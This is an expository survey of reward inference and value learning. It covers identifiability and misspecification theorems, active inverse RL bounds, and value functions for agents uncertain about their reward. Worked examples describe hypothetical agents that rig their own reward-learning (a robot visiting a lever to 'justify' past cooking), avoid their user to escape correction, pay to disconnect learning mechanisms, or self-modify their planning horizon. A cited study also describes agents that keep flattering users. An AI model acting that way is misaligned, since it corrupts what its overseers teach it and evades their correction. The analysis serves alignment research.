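The second explanation works because the worst option under −R is the best option under R. All three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Unlike the ambiguity about fruit, this one may remain after observation in any number of other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any plan and any reward function.

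When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The habit explanation is barely longer than that, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. Another short pair has a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Turning a sensible pair (p, R) into its opposite (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs, so preferring the simplest pair cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

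A simplicity prior may also favour the empty explanations over the sensible one. If the prior halves with every extra bit of program, a sensible pair that is 20 bits longer than the habit pair starts out about a million times less likely, and no observed behaviour will change that ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex, but do not prove it. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People's judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked.

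The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

People work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One way to add such assumptions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. These wants are exact opposites, but both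 lead her to call. If her reasoning starts from her cards, she probably wants the money, but an observer needs further assumptions to tell which part of her brain represents the cards.

de Font-Reaulx assumes more structure in the mind. People value some things as means to others, so an agent can infer wants from other wants as well as from actions. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably wants to avoid flu, and an agent that knows she cares about her health can infer that she does not want a scorpion in her bedroom, even if she has never met one. This helps with wants that people never get a chance to show. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it takes for granted that people choose sensible means to their ends, which already excludes the planner that picks the worst option.

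The agent can also learn from examples how behaviour relates to what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on behaviour whose reward function is already known, and that behaviour can be suboptimal in any way. The method still relies on assumptions in its labels, because someone had to know what those people wanted. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier attempt to learn the choice model and the reward function in two separate steps met significant practical difficulties.

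### What updating converges to when every candidate is wrong

Adding assumptions only helps if they are close enough to the truth. Consider an agent with a short list of candidates, watching a person make the same kind of choice again and again. Let P*(c) be the frequency with which the person really makes choice c. The usual measure of how badly a candidate R predicts these choices is its Kullback–Leibler divergence:

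D(R) = Σ_c P*(c) · log(P*(c) / P(c | R))

D(R) is 0 if the candidate R predicts the frequencies exactly, and positive otherwise. If the choices are independent, the log-odds of R₁ against R₂ grow by D(R₂) − D(R₁) per choice on average. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smallest D, even if that candidate is wrong.

Suppose an owner would rather get the washing done but finds cooking tempting, and so cooks 60% of the time. The agent considers only "prefers cooking" and "prefers washing", with β = 1, so it predicts cooking either 73% or 27% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but the first is closer (D ≈ 0.04, against 0.24 for the second). The log-odds of "prefers cooking" therefore grow by about 0.2 per choice on average. Starting from equal priors, the agent typically gives "prefers cooking" a probability of about 0.88 after 10 choices, 0.993 after 25 and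 0.99995 after 50.

The agent grows more confident even though no candidate fits well, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. The agent could notice that it expected cooking 73% of the time and saw it 60% of the time, but lowering β to match the data would not correct the inferred preference. At a β of about 0.41, "prefers cooking" predicts exactly 60%, so the model fits perfectly but is still wrong about what the owner wants. In a blog post on this problem, Evans and a co-author warned that a model's accuracy on observed data is weak evidence that it has inferred hidden quantities correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong choice model, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

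An agent that acts while it learns also affects which wrong answer it reaches. A robot that walks its owner past the donut shop every day may become certain that the owner prefers donuts, while one that takes another street may become equally certain about the café. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a related problem in AI agents that choose between honest and flattering answers. In its model, an agent with a mistaken picture of its environment becomes certain of the one candidate explanation that fits best, and it can go on flattering people even when honesty brings more reward.

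### How accurate the choice model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard choice models tolerate when data are unlimited. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the agent will learn a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the formula. The tempted owner fails this condition by taking the worse action more often. If the agent needs the right ranking of all policies, including bad ones, the model can be wrong only about β. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

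They also found that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if it is wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards or how the environment responds to actions. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that nothing guarantees this. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. However small the error in the discount rate or the environment model, they could not guarantee that the learned reward function would be less than 0.5 from the true one, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart.

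Potential shaping helps explain the result for discounting. With a discount factor γ, the bonus that cancels is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). A bonus that cancels at γ = 0.90 leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ at each step if γ is really 0.91. This remainder is small only if Φ is small, and the person's choices don't limit the size of Φ.

An arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a reward function with nearly the opposite ranking. This holds for any choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one. For example, with β = 1, an owner who values cooking 0.01 more than washing cooks 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference cooks 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two.

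These are worst-case results. A single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The distance measure also ignores how much the person cares, so it counts the confusion between those two owners as a total failure even though neither would mind much. The theorems allow a very wide range of reward functions, and Skalse and Abate point out that a narrower set might exclude the problematic pairs, provided it still contains the true reward function. The results are a good reason not to assume that a slightly wrong choice model is safe, but they do not show how often a typical one fails.

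In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) also found that small, maliciously chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model, and they tested this on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, a unique best-fitting reward function, rarely holds in practice. They also object that the distance between two reward functions can be tiny by Hong and Bhatia's measure even when their rankings are opposite.

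*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a better rate from a different assumption. If the person behaves exactly as the choice model predicts for some reward function close to their real one, the loss grows only with the square of the gap between the two functions. A wrong β only rescales the reward. This result is compatible with the negative theorems, which concern people whose behaviour is close to what the model predicts for some reward function but whose real reward function may not be close to that one. The tempted owner does not satisfy the assumption, because the reward function that explains their choices favours cooking and their real one favours washing.

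Guarantees are also possible when people act imperfectly in particular ways. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, or that the person's behaviour approaches the Boltzmann-rational policy. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

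## How fast interaction can reveal a reward function

An agent that takes part in a person's activities can change the situations in which the person chooses, so it can learn things that an onlooker might never find out. Suppose an owner always picks the better of two chores. Under one candidate reward function, cooking is worth 0.3 more than mopping, and under another it is worth 0.7 more. When the saucepan and the mop are both within reach, the owner cooks under either candidate, so an agent that only watches can never tell which is correct. If a robot puts the saucepan on a high shelf, having to fetch it reduces the value of cooking by 0.5. Cooking is then worth 0.2 less than mopping under the first candidate and 0.2 more under the second, so the owner's next choice shows which candidate is correct.

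If the agent knows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, it can set the penalty or bonus so that each choice halves the remaining range. After seven choices, the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the true difference.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved a theorem about this search in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, a person has lasting concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, and each task adds another reward, such as one for parking the car. The agent knows the environment and the task's reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards. If the agent can choose the tasks freely, it can find the lasting reward of every state to within ε from a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε).

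The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers every state. The agent designs an environment in which the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state worth 0, so a complete policy answers one yes-or-no question about each state. A real robot can move objects such as a saucepan, but it cannot redesign its owner's whole environment for each question.

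### An agent that acts and accepts corrections

Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even one designed to make the agent fail. The agent proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates the best plan only if the proposal is worse by more than ε. A plan's features are a list x of d numbers, each measuring how much the plan provides of one thing the person might care about. The plan's value is (θ + R)·x, the sum of its features weighted by θ + R. The agent knows the task's weights R, but not the person's weights θ, which lie between −1 and 1.

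1. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible θ.
2. Receive a task, with its weights R and the features of each available plan.
3. Take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the current guess, and propose the plan x with the highest value of (c + R)·x.
4. If the person accepts the plan, keep the ellipsoid and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, observe the person's plan x* and discard every θ in the ellipsoid for which (θ − c)·(x* − x) is negative.
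6. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and return to step 2.

The agent proposed x because x looked at least as good as x* under the guess c. The person objected because x* is better than x by more than ε under the true θ. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε, so step 5 never rules out the true θ.

Each mistake cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and multiplies its volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts also never remove weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones, which limits how small the ellipsoid can get. Together these facts limit the number of mistakes:

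mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

With d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, the ellipsoid method makes at most about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of how many tasks arrive or how many plans each one offers. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant multiple of d · log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, so the ellipsoid method may make roughly d times as many mistakes as necessary.

The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. An agent that gets the same task every day can do well by copying the person, without ever learning θ, and then make a mistake years later when an unfamiliar task arrives. The bound also assumes that the person can correct a mistake before the next task, but in a one-life run a burnt pizza can't be undone. Finally, it relies on the person's demonstrations being optimal, since a single suboptimal one can permanently rule out the true θ.

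Full plans are hard for a person to provide, so Amin and colleagues also analysed a version in which the person watches the agent act. When the agent takes an action that is more than ε worse than the best one, the person demonstrates what they would do from that point, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach the situation where the agent went wrong. One demonstration is noisy evidence about a policy, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε².

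Later work often measures regret, the total reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026), situations arrive at random, and the agent acts on its current estimate before seeing the expert's action. Its regret after T rounds is at most of order d · log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound. If an adversary chooses the situations instead, a similar greedy strategy can have regret proportional to T.

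An agent learns more slowly from imperfect demonstrators. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows arbitrary demonstrations and N candidate reward functions, and gives a regret bound of order √(T · log N). Because the demonstrations may be poor, the bound can only guarantee that the agent does nearly as well as the demonstrator.

### Committing to a policy and watching the response

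A correction comes after the agent has acted. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the agent announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the person then chooses the best response. The two share one reward function, which only the person knows. In the paper's example, the person steers a cart through a maze while the agent decides which doors to unlock, so choosing a policy amounts to designing a maze for the person.

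If the agent can create any environment dynamics it likes, for every reward function there is a single policy whose best response identifies that function, up to adding a constant and rescaling. The agent cannot simply play this policy, because the right policy depends on the unknown reward, but it can test any guess in one episode.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also gave an algorithm that does not need such complete control. It keeps all the reward functions under which every response so far was optimal, picks one using a randomly chosen objective, and commits to a policy that would be best if that function were correct. The average regret goes to zero provided that every reward function that would mislead the agent can be ruled out by some response, and that the person breaks ties at random. They did not prove how fast this happens, and they left bounds on the regret as an open question.

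They also tested people who were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, without giving the agent the value of β. In the maze and in randomly generated environments, responses to new policies improved the reward estimate much more than further responses to the same policy. But noisy people make planning harder, because the best policy to commit to may depend on where the episode starts.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* drops the assumption that the person and the agent share a goal. Its algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the estimate of the person's reward to make their observed behaviour more likely. The outer loop adjusts the agent's policy to increase the agent's own reward, accounting for how that policy will affect the inner loop's estimate. After K rounds of the outer loop, the average squared gradient is at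 most of order 1/√K.

The gradient measures how much a small change would improve the outcome, so this guarantee means the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help. That point may not be the best one, and the error in the reward may shrink at a different rate. If the person's reward is linear in its parameters, a further result limits the gap in total reward between the person's real policy and the learned one. That limit shrinks as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. In four simulated environments, the agent's final reward was within 5% of what a system given both true reward functions achieved. In a navigation task with a robot and a person, wrongly assuming a shared goal lowered the robot's score from about −21 to −54.

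### Choosing the most informative demonstration

An agent that can ask for demonstrations should ask where it expects to learn the most. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which seeing the person's choice c in situation s will reduce the agent's uncertainty about R:

EIG(s) = Σ_R P(R) · Σ_c P(c | R, s) · log(P(c | R, s) / P(c | s))

Here P(c | s) is the agent's prediction averaged over the candidates. In the earlier example, cooking is worth either 0.3 or 0.7 more than washing to the owner, with the two equally likely. If the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, one choice provides about 0.02 bits of information when the saucepan is within reach and about 0.47 bits when it is on the shelf. With β = 1, one choice provides about 0.007 bits in both cases, because the owner's choices are so noisy that moving the saucepan hardly helps.

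*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for this kind of selection with noisy demonstrations. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that the agent knows how the environment works. The agent chooses the state from which the person starts. Its goal is a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, loses less than ε compared with the best one. It therefore tries to learn whether its planned actions are correct, nearly correct or wrong, rather than the reward itself. For example, once it knows to avoid lava, it doesn't need to learn exactly how bad lava is.

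The proof shows that, until the agent reaches its target, a demonstration in at least one state has an expected information gain no smaller than a fixed minimum. Dividing the agent's initial uncertainty, which is finite, by that minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. This limit is very loose. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size with the same β, ε and δ, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited squares reached the target within 50 queries.

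The measure used to choose demonstrations can decide whether the agent learns at all. An earlier rule asked for demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. One test grid contained a "jail" square that nobody could leave, where every action had the same result and the person acted at random. The rule selected the jail every time, so the agent learned nothing useful, while both information-gain methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) had also found that a whole demonstration taught the agent more than a single action, but that an equal number of actions in separately chosen states taught it more than the whole demonstration.

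Some agents can choose the environment as well as the starting point. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that first tries each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most new information. After n demonstrations, the worst loss across those environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, and having more environments to choose from does not worsen this rate.

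In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. This version often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A person in such a maze wanders at random, so the agent can infer that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. Some error may remain in an environment unlike any available, however many demonstrations the agent collects.

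These methods assume that the agent knows how each environment works. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies an agent that must also learn this. A person who recommends the path to a carrot may prefer the treasure on another path but know that it is very hard to reach, so the agent must explore the paths to interpret the advice. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the agent needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This matches the bound for sampling evenly from a simulator that can start anywhere. In a test with four paths, however, sampling evenly from a simulator took about 1,900 samples, compared with about 10,800 for the paper's method and about 17,800 for random exploration.

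### People who are still learning

Most of these results assume that the person already knows how to get what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The paper defines the "inverse bandit" problem, in which an observer who sees the choices but not the payoffs has to infer how good each option is. A person who is exploring tries options that an expert would ignore, and how soon they give up on each one is evidence of its value. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that an observer can use this evidence to estimate the value of every option from one person's behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer the reward function from the changes between successive policies, assuming that the person always moves in the direction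 of steepest improvement.

Giles and Chan's button-pressing learner revealed a preference for apples or bananas that an expert would not have shown. They found the same effect in larger simulations. They built an environment with four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so an expert would behave identically under all of them. The choices of a learner with β = 5 eventually revealed which one was the true reward function. The simulated learners initially valued every action at 0, so a shaping bonus that would have cancelled out for an expert made the actions they had tried look better or worse than the rest.

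Learners are not always more informative than experts. In a five-by-five grid, a learner revealed more than an expert when both had β = 2, but less when β was 10 for both. The observer also needs to know that the person is learning, but in most cases it could still infer the reward well even if it had the details of the learning rule wrong.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into an online problem, in which an observer updates its estimate of the reward after each of the person's actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the person's total reward after T steps is at most f(T) below what they would get by always making the best choice. An observer that assumes the person's latest choice is the best one has a shortfall of at most f(T) + 1, because it makes the same choices one step later. If the person's shortfall after 10,000 steps is 100, the observer's is at most 101. When there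 are several states, the observer copies the person's last choice in each, and its shortfall is at most f(T) plus the number of states.

This observer learns what to do, but not how much the person prefers one option to another. Someone who always picks the first option has no shortfall, whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. No observer can tell these cases apart, so for any method there is some person for whom the total error in the estimated reward grows in proportion to T.

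The observer can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational and has reward estimates that converge to the truth. The observer can then infer the differences between rewards from how often the person chooses each option. With β = 1, someone who cooks 73% of the time and washes 27% of the time values cooking more than washing by log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If the person's total estimation error grows like √T, the observer's grows at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error per step shrinks towards zero.

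The bound is weak when the person rarely picks some option, because it contains a factor of one over the probability of the rarest choice. With β = 10 and two options whose values differ by 1, that factor is about 22,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that similar bounds hold for how well the observer predicts the person's choice probabilities.

### The assumption of a fixed reward

These models assume that the reward function behind a person's choices stays the same even if the person learns, makes mistakes or responds to a new maze. They also assume that the agent's questions can change the person's choices without changing the reward function. If the reward function did change, answers from different situations might not describe the same one, so combining them might not work.

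In the saucepan search, a single reaction from the owner can lead the agent to the wrong value. Suppose cooking is worth 0.3 more than washing, and the agent has already narrowed the difference to between 0 and 1. It puts the saucepan on the shelf, which makes cooking worth 0.5 less, so the owner should now wash. But the owner is annoyed that the saucepan was moved and cooks anyway. The agent concludes that the difference is at least 0.5 and rules out the true value. Even if every later choice reflects the true difference of 0.3, the search will close in on 0.5, and the range will keep halving just as it would have without the error.

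## How an uncertain agent scores its plans

An agent that has narrowed down what its owner wants, correctly or not, still has to choose what to do. If it knew the right reward function R, it could score each policy by the reward it should expect from following it. This score is the policy's value:

V(hₘ, π) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · R(hₙ)

The sum runs over all the complete histories hₙ that could follow from the current history hₘ.

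When the agent is unsure of R, it can replace R with an average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by its beliefs. Those beliefs will change during the run, so the agent has to choose whether to use its current beliefs, the ones it will have at the end, or the ones it will have at each step. It also has to decide whether to count reward from earlier steps. With a known reward function, counting past reward makes no difference, because the past is the same under every plan. But if the agent's beliefs about reward can still change, the value it assigns to its past actions can change too, so counting past reward can affect which plan it chooses.

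### Dewey's value learner

The value learner that Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* uses the beliefs at the end. Before choosing an action, it considers every complete history that might follow, works out what it would then believe about the reward function, and scores the history by those beliefs. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, a) · Σ_R P(R | hₙ) · R(hₙ)

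The first factor is the probability of the history if the agent takes action a now. The second is the probability of each candidate given that whole history, including observations the agent has not yet made.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post about Dewey's proposal, explains the rule with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone thinks the recipient is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check before it delivers. Suppose delivering to the right place scores 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores its plans by its present beliefs, either destination is worth 0.5, so checking first is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the drone does better to guess. Under Dewey's rule, checking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the drone will end the run certain that it went to the right place, while guessing is worth 0.5.

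The drone would choose its eventual destination based on what it had learned about the person's location. The calculation with present beliefs is wrong because it treats the destination and the location as unrelated.

The delivery robot in the Arbital essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had a worse version of this fault because it maximised only its best guess, home delivery, to which it gave a probability of 60%. Averaging over both candidates reduces the problem but does not remove it. By the robot's present beliefs, going straight home is worth 0.6. Meeting the user leads to home 60% of the time and to the office 40% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot would still give up as much as 0.08 in value to stay out of sight, down from 0.4 when it used only its best guess. Under Dewey's rule, meeting the user is worth 1 and avoiding them is worth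 0.6, so the robot would take a detour that lost up to 0.4 in value to find the user.

An agent that scores plans using its present beliefs about what the user wants treats its goal as fixed for the purposes of the plan. Information about traffic can help it reach that goal, but it has no reason to ask what the user wants, because the answer can't help it reach that goal and may lead it to pursue something else later.

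Christiano regards Dewey's rule as one of two workable fixes. Under this rule, the agent's definition of what is valuable stays the same and only its factual beliefs change, so it values information about the user's wants the same way it values information about traffic. Its beliefs must take future observations into account, because conditioning only on past ones reproduces the faulty rule.

The other repair is for the robot to learn what the user thinks of its methods as well as its results. If asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction, the user would predictably say no. Christiano finds Dewey's rule more intuitively attractive, but harder to apply when the robot cannot compute the probabilities it needs. Learning about methods is less principled but easier to adapt to limited memory and approximate inference.

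### Four value functions

In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong makes the same choice as Dewey and compares it with three alternatives. Let r_R(hₜ) be the reward that candidate R gives at step t, so R(hₙ) is the sum of these rewards over the run. Each of the four definitions assigns a score to every complete history, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

The definition that Armstrong defends uses the beliefs at the end of the run and counts reward from the whole run:

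Σ_R P(R | hₙ) · [r_R(h₁) + … + r_R(hₙ)]

A "future-regarding" agent also uses the beliefs at the end, but it drops the reward from the m steps it has already taken:

Σ_R P(R | hₙ) · [r_R(hₘ₊₁) + … + r_R(hₙ)]

A "change-averse" agent judges the whole run by the beliefs it has now:

Σ_R P(R | hₘ) · [r_R(h₁) + … + r_R(hₙ)]

A "volatile" agent judges the reward at each step by the beliefs it has at that step:

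Σ_R P(R | h₁) · r_R(h₁) + … + Σ_R P(R | hₙ) · r_R(hₙ)

Three possible sources of beliefs and two ways of treating past reward give six combinations but only four different agents. A change-averse agent makes the same decisions whether or not it counts past reward, because its present beliefs give that reward the same value whatever happens next. So does a volatile agent, because it settles each step's reward at that step. Past reward affects decisions only when the agent judges it by beliefs that can still change.

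### The robot with two levers

Armstrong tests these definitions on the household robot whose reward function depends on which lever it visited last. The washing lever is one square west of the robot's starting point, and the cooking lever is two squares east. Until it visits a lever, the robot considers the two chores equally likely.

As before, the pizzas are worth a total of 1 under the cooking function, and the mud is worth 0.5 under the washing function. Each turn subtracts 0.05, except the last, when the robot turns itself off. Under the defended definition, some of the possible runs score as follows.

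| What the robot does before switching off | Last lever | Cooking function | Washing function | Defended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | None | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cooks, then washes | None | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cooks, then visits the cooking lever | Cooking | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Visits the cooking lever, then cooks | Cooking | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Washes, then visits the washing lever | Washing | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

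The highest-scoring plan, at 0.80, is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and switch off. The walk earns nothing under either reward function. Its only purpose is to "justify" the cooking, as Armstrong puts it, because the robot ends the run certain that cooking was right and the pizzas count for 1 instead of 0.5. Switching off right after cooking would do better under both functions, but it scores only 0.45 because the robot would still be unsure whether cooking was right. Armstrong blames this on the levers rather than the formula, because the levers are a bad way to decide what the robot should value.

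The future-regarding robot starts with the same plan, also worth 0.80, because there is no past reward to leave out yet. It cooks the pizzas and returns to the middle square. By then the cooking is in the past, and the robot has three main options.

| What the robot does next | Reward still to come | Past reward, by the final beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the cooking lever | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
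| Washes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Washes and visits the washing lever, in either order | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

A robot that uses the defended definition ranks these options by their totals and keeps to the plan. The future-regarding robot counts only the reward still to come, so it chooses the option with the lowest total.

The robot's total depends on whether it visits the washing lever or washes the mud first. If it visits the lever first, it then washes the mud and finishes with 0.25. If it washes first, it changes its plan again and switches off without visiting the lever, because the only reason to visit was to make the washing count, and the washing is now in the past too. It finishes with 0.60, still unsure which chore was right.

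A future-regarding robot that foresees all this can do a little better by limiting its later incentives. It washes the mud first, which removes any later reason to visit the washing lever. Next it visits the cooking lever, because it predicts that it would not do so once the pizzas were cooked. Then it goes back to cook them. This takes seven penalized turns and leaves a total of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The washing earns nothing under the robot's final reward function. But if the robot left the mud alone, it could gain another 0.30 after cooking by switching to the washing lever and washing, and the pizzas would then be worth nothing.

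The change-averse robot does not have this problem on this floor plan. It gives each reward function a weight of one half, so it plans to cook, wash and switch off, which scores 0.60, and its route does not pass either lever. Armstrong therefore moves the levers into the rooms where the chores are, so that the robot cannot cook without also setting its reward function to cooking.

The plan is still worth 0.60 at the start. But once the robot has cooked the pizzas, it becomes certain that cooking is right, so it switches off instead of wasting turns on washing. The run is worth 0.45 by its original beliefs and 0.95 by its new ones. If the robot could foresee this at the start, it would give up as much as 0.15 in value to have the levers disconnected. It has the same fault as the delivery robot, because both treat a change in their beliefs about reward as a loss.

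With the levers back at the two ends, the volatile robot visits the cooking lever and cooks the pizzas, collecting 1. It then visits the washing lever and washes the mud, collecting another 0.5. Penalties for nine turns subtract 0.45, so its total is 1.05. Neither reward function could give that much, since the most any run can earn is 0.95 under the cooking function and 0.45 under the washing function. This run earns 0.55 under the cooking function and 0.05 under the washing function. The robot reaches 1.05 because, when it does each chore, it scores that chore by the function that rewards it.

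### Plans that the agent will carry out

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it considers best at the start is still best, by its own later standards, at every point the plan leads to. The change-averse and future-regarding agents are not dynamically consistent. They behave like the people Evans and colleagues modelled, who set off for the vegetarian café but ate donuts when they reached the donut shop. The future-regarding robot that washes the mud first is like the sophisticated walker who takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

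The defended and volatile definitions are both dynamically consistent. In each of them, the score of a complete history does not depend on how far through the run the agent is when it does the scoring. The value of a policy today is therefore the average of its values one step later:

V(hₘ, π) = Σ_a Σ_o P(a | hₘ, π) · P(o | hₘa, ξ) · V(hₘao, π)

Suppose after some step the agent found a better way to continue. If it had included that continuation in its plan from the start, the average would have been higher, so the original plan would not have been the best one. This argument fails for the other two definitions because their scores depend on m. The change-averse agent takes its beliefs from hₘ, and the future-regarding agent counts reward only from step m + 1.

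The amount of past reward that the future-regarding agent leaves out depends on what it ends up believing. In the second table, that amount is 0.90, 0.40 or −0.10, and these differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of the plans.

Consistency is a weak requirement, since an agent that never learned anything would also satisfy it. Armstrong rejects the volatile definition because, in his judgement, an agent that switches its reward function back and forth before acting is not what anyone means by a learner. He offers no theorem against it. The defended definition also lets the robot use the levers, and its main advantage in this example is that it stops the robot from counting the pizzas by one reward function and the mud by another. The two definitions always lead to the same actions if the agent cannot push its beliefs about reward in either direction on average, but this cannot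 be guaranteed for a robot with levers.

Consistency is also hard to keep in practice. The defended definition and Dewey's rule both require the agent to look ahead to the end of the run, which usually takes too much computation. A common shortcut, used in Go programs, is to look only N steps ahead, but then the end date moves one step later with every step. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, this gives the agent a reason to make its later decisions serve the same end date as its present ones. It can do this by altering itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on.

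A comment under the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. The hedonist takes out a loan due just after that and plans to enjoy the money in the meantime. Two years later, the repayment falls within the hedonist's next three years, and worrying about it prevents any enjoyment. The best plan by the original standard is to take the loan and also make sure not to care about the repayment later. An agent that cannot alter itself may instead make worse moves now to restrict its later options.

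For an agent learning its reward function, the moving end date also moves the point from which it takes its beliefs. An approximation to a consistent rule can therefore have much the same problem as inconsistent rules. According to the post, value learners have good properties but are computationally unrealistic and do not combine well with approximation.

### One reward function in place of many

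Because the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues scores only complete histories, it has no past reward to drop. The value of a policy is the expected reward under the function that the agent will have learned by the end:

V(hₘ, ρ, π, ξ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ)

This is the defended definition, with R(hₙ) standing for the whole sum of rewards. The inner sum contains nothing but the complete history, the learning process and the candidate reward functions, all of which are settled once hₙ is. It is therefore a reward function in its own right, which the paper writes as R^ρ:

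R^ρ(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ)

An agent that maximises value while learning its reward function by ρ behaves as if it knew from the start that its reward function was R^ρ. For the robot with levers, R^ρ is the last column of the first table. Under this function, a pair of cooked pizzas is worth 1 if the robot visited the cooking lever last, 0.5 if it visited neither lever, and 0 if it visited the washing lever last.

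The collapse explains why the defended definition is consistent, since an agent with one known reward function has no reason to abandon its plans. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same observation about Dewey's formula. If the utility and the rule for changing the utility function both depend only on the history, combining them gives another utility function of the history.

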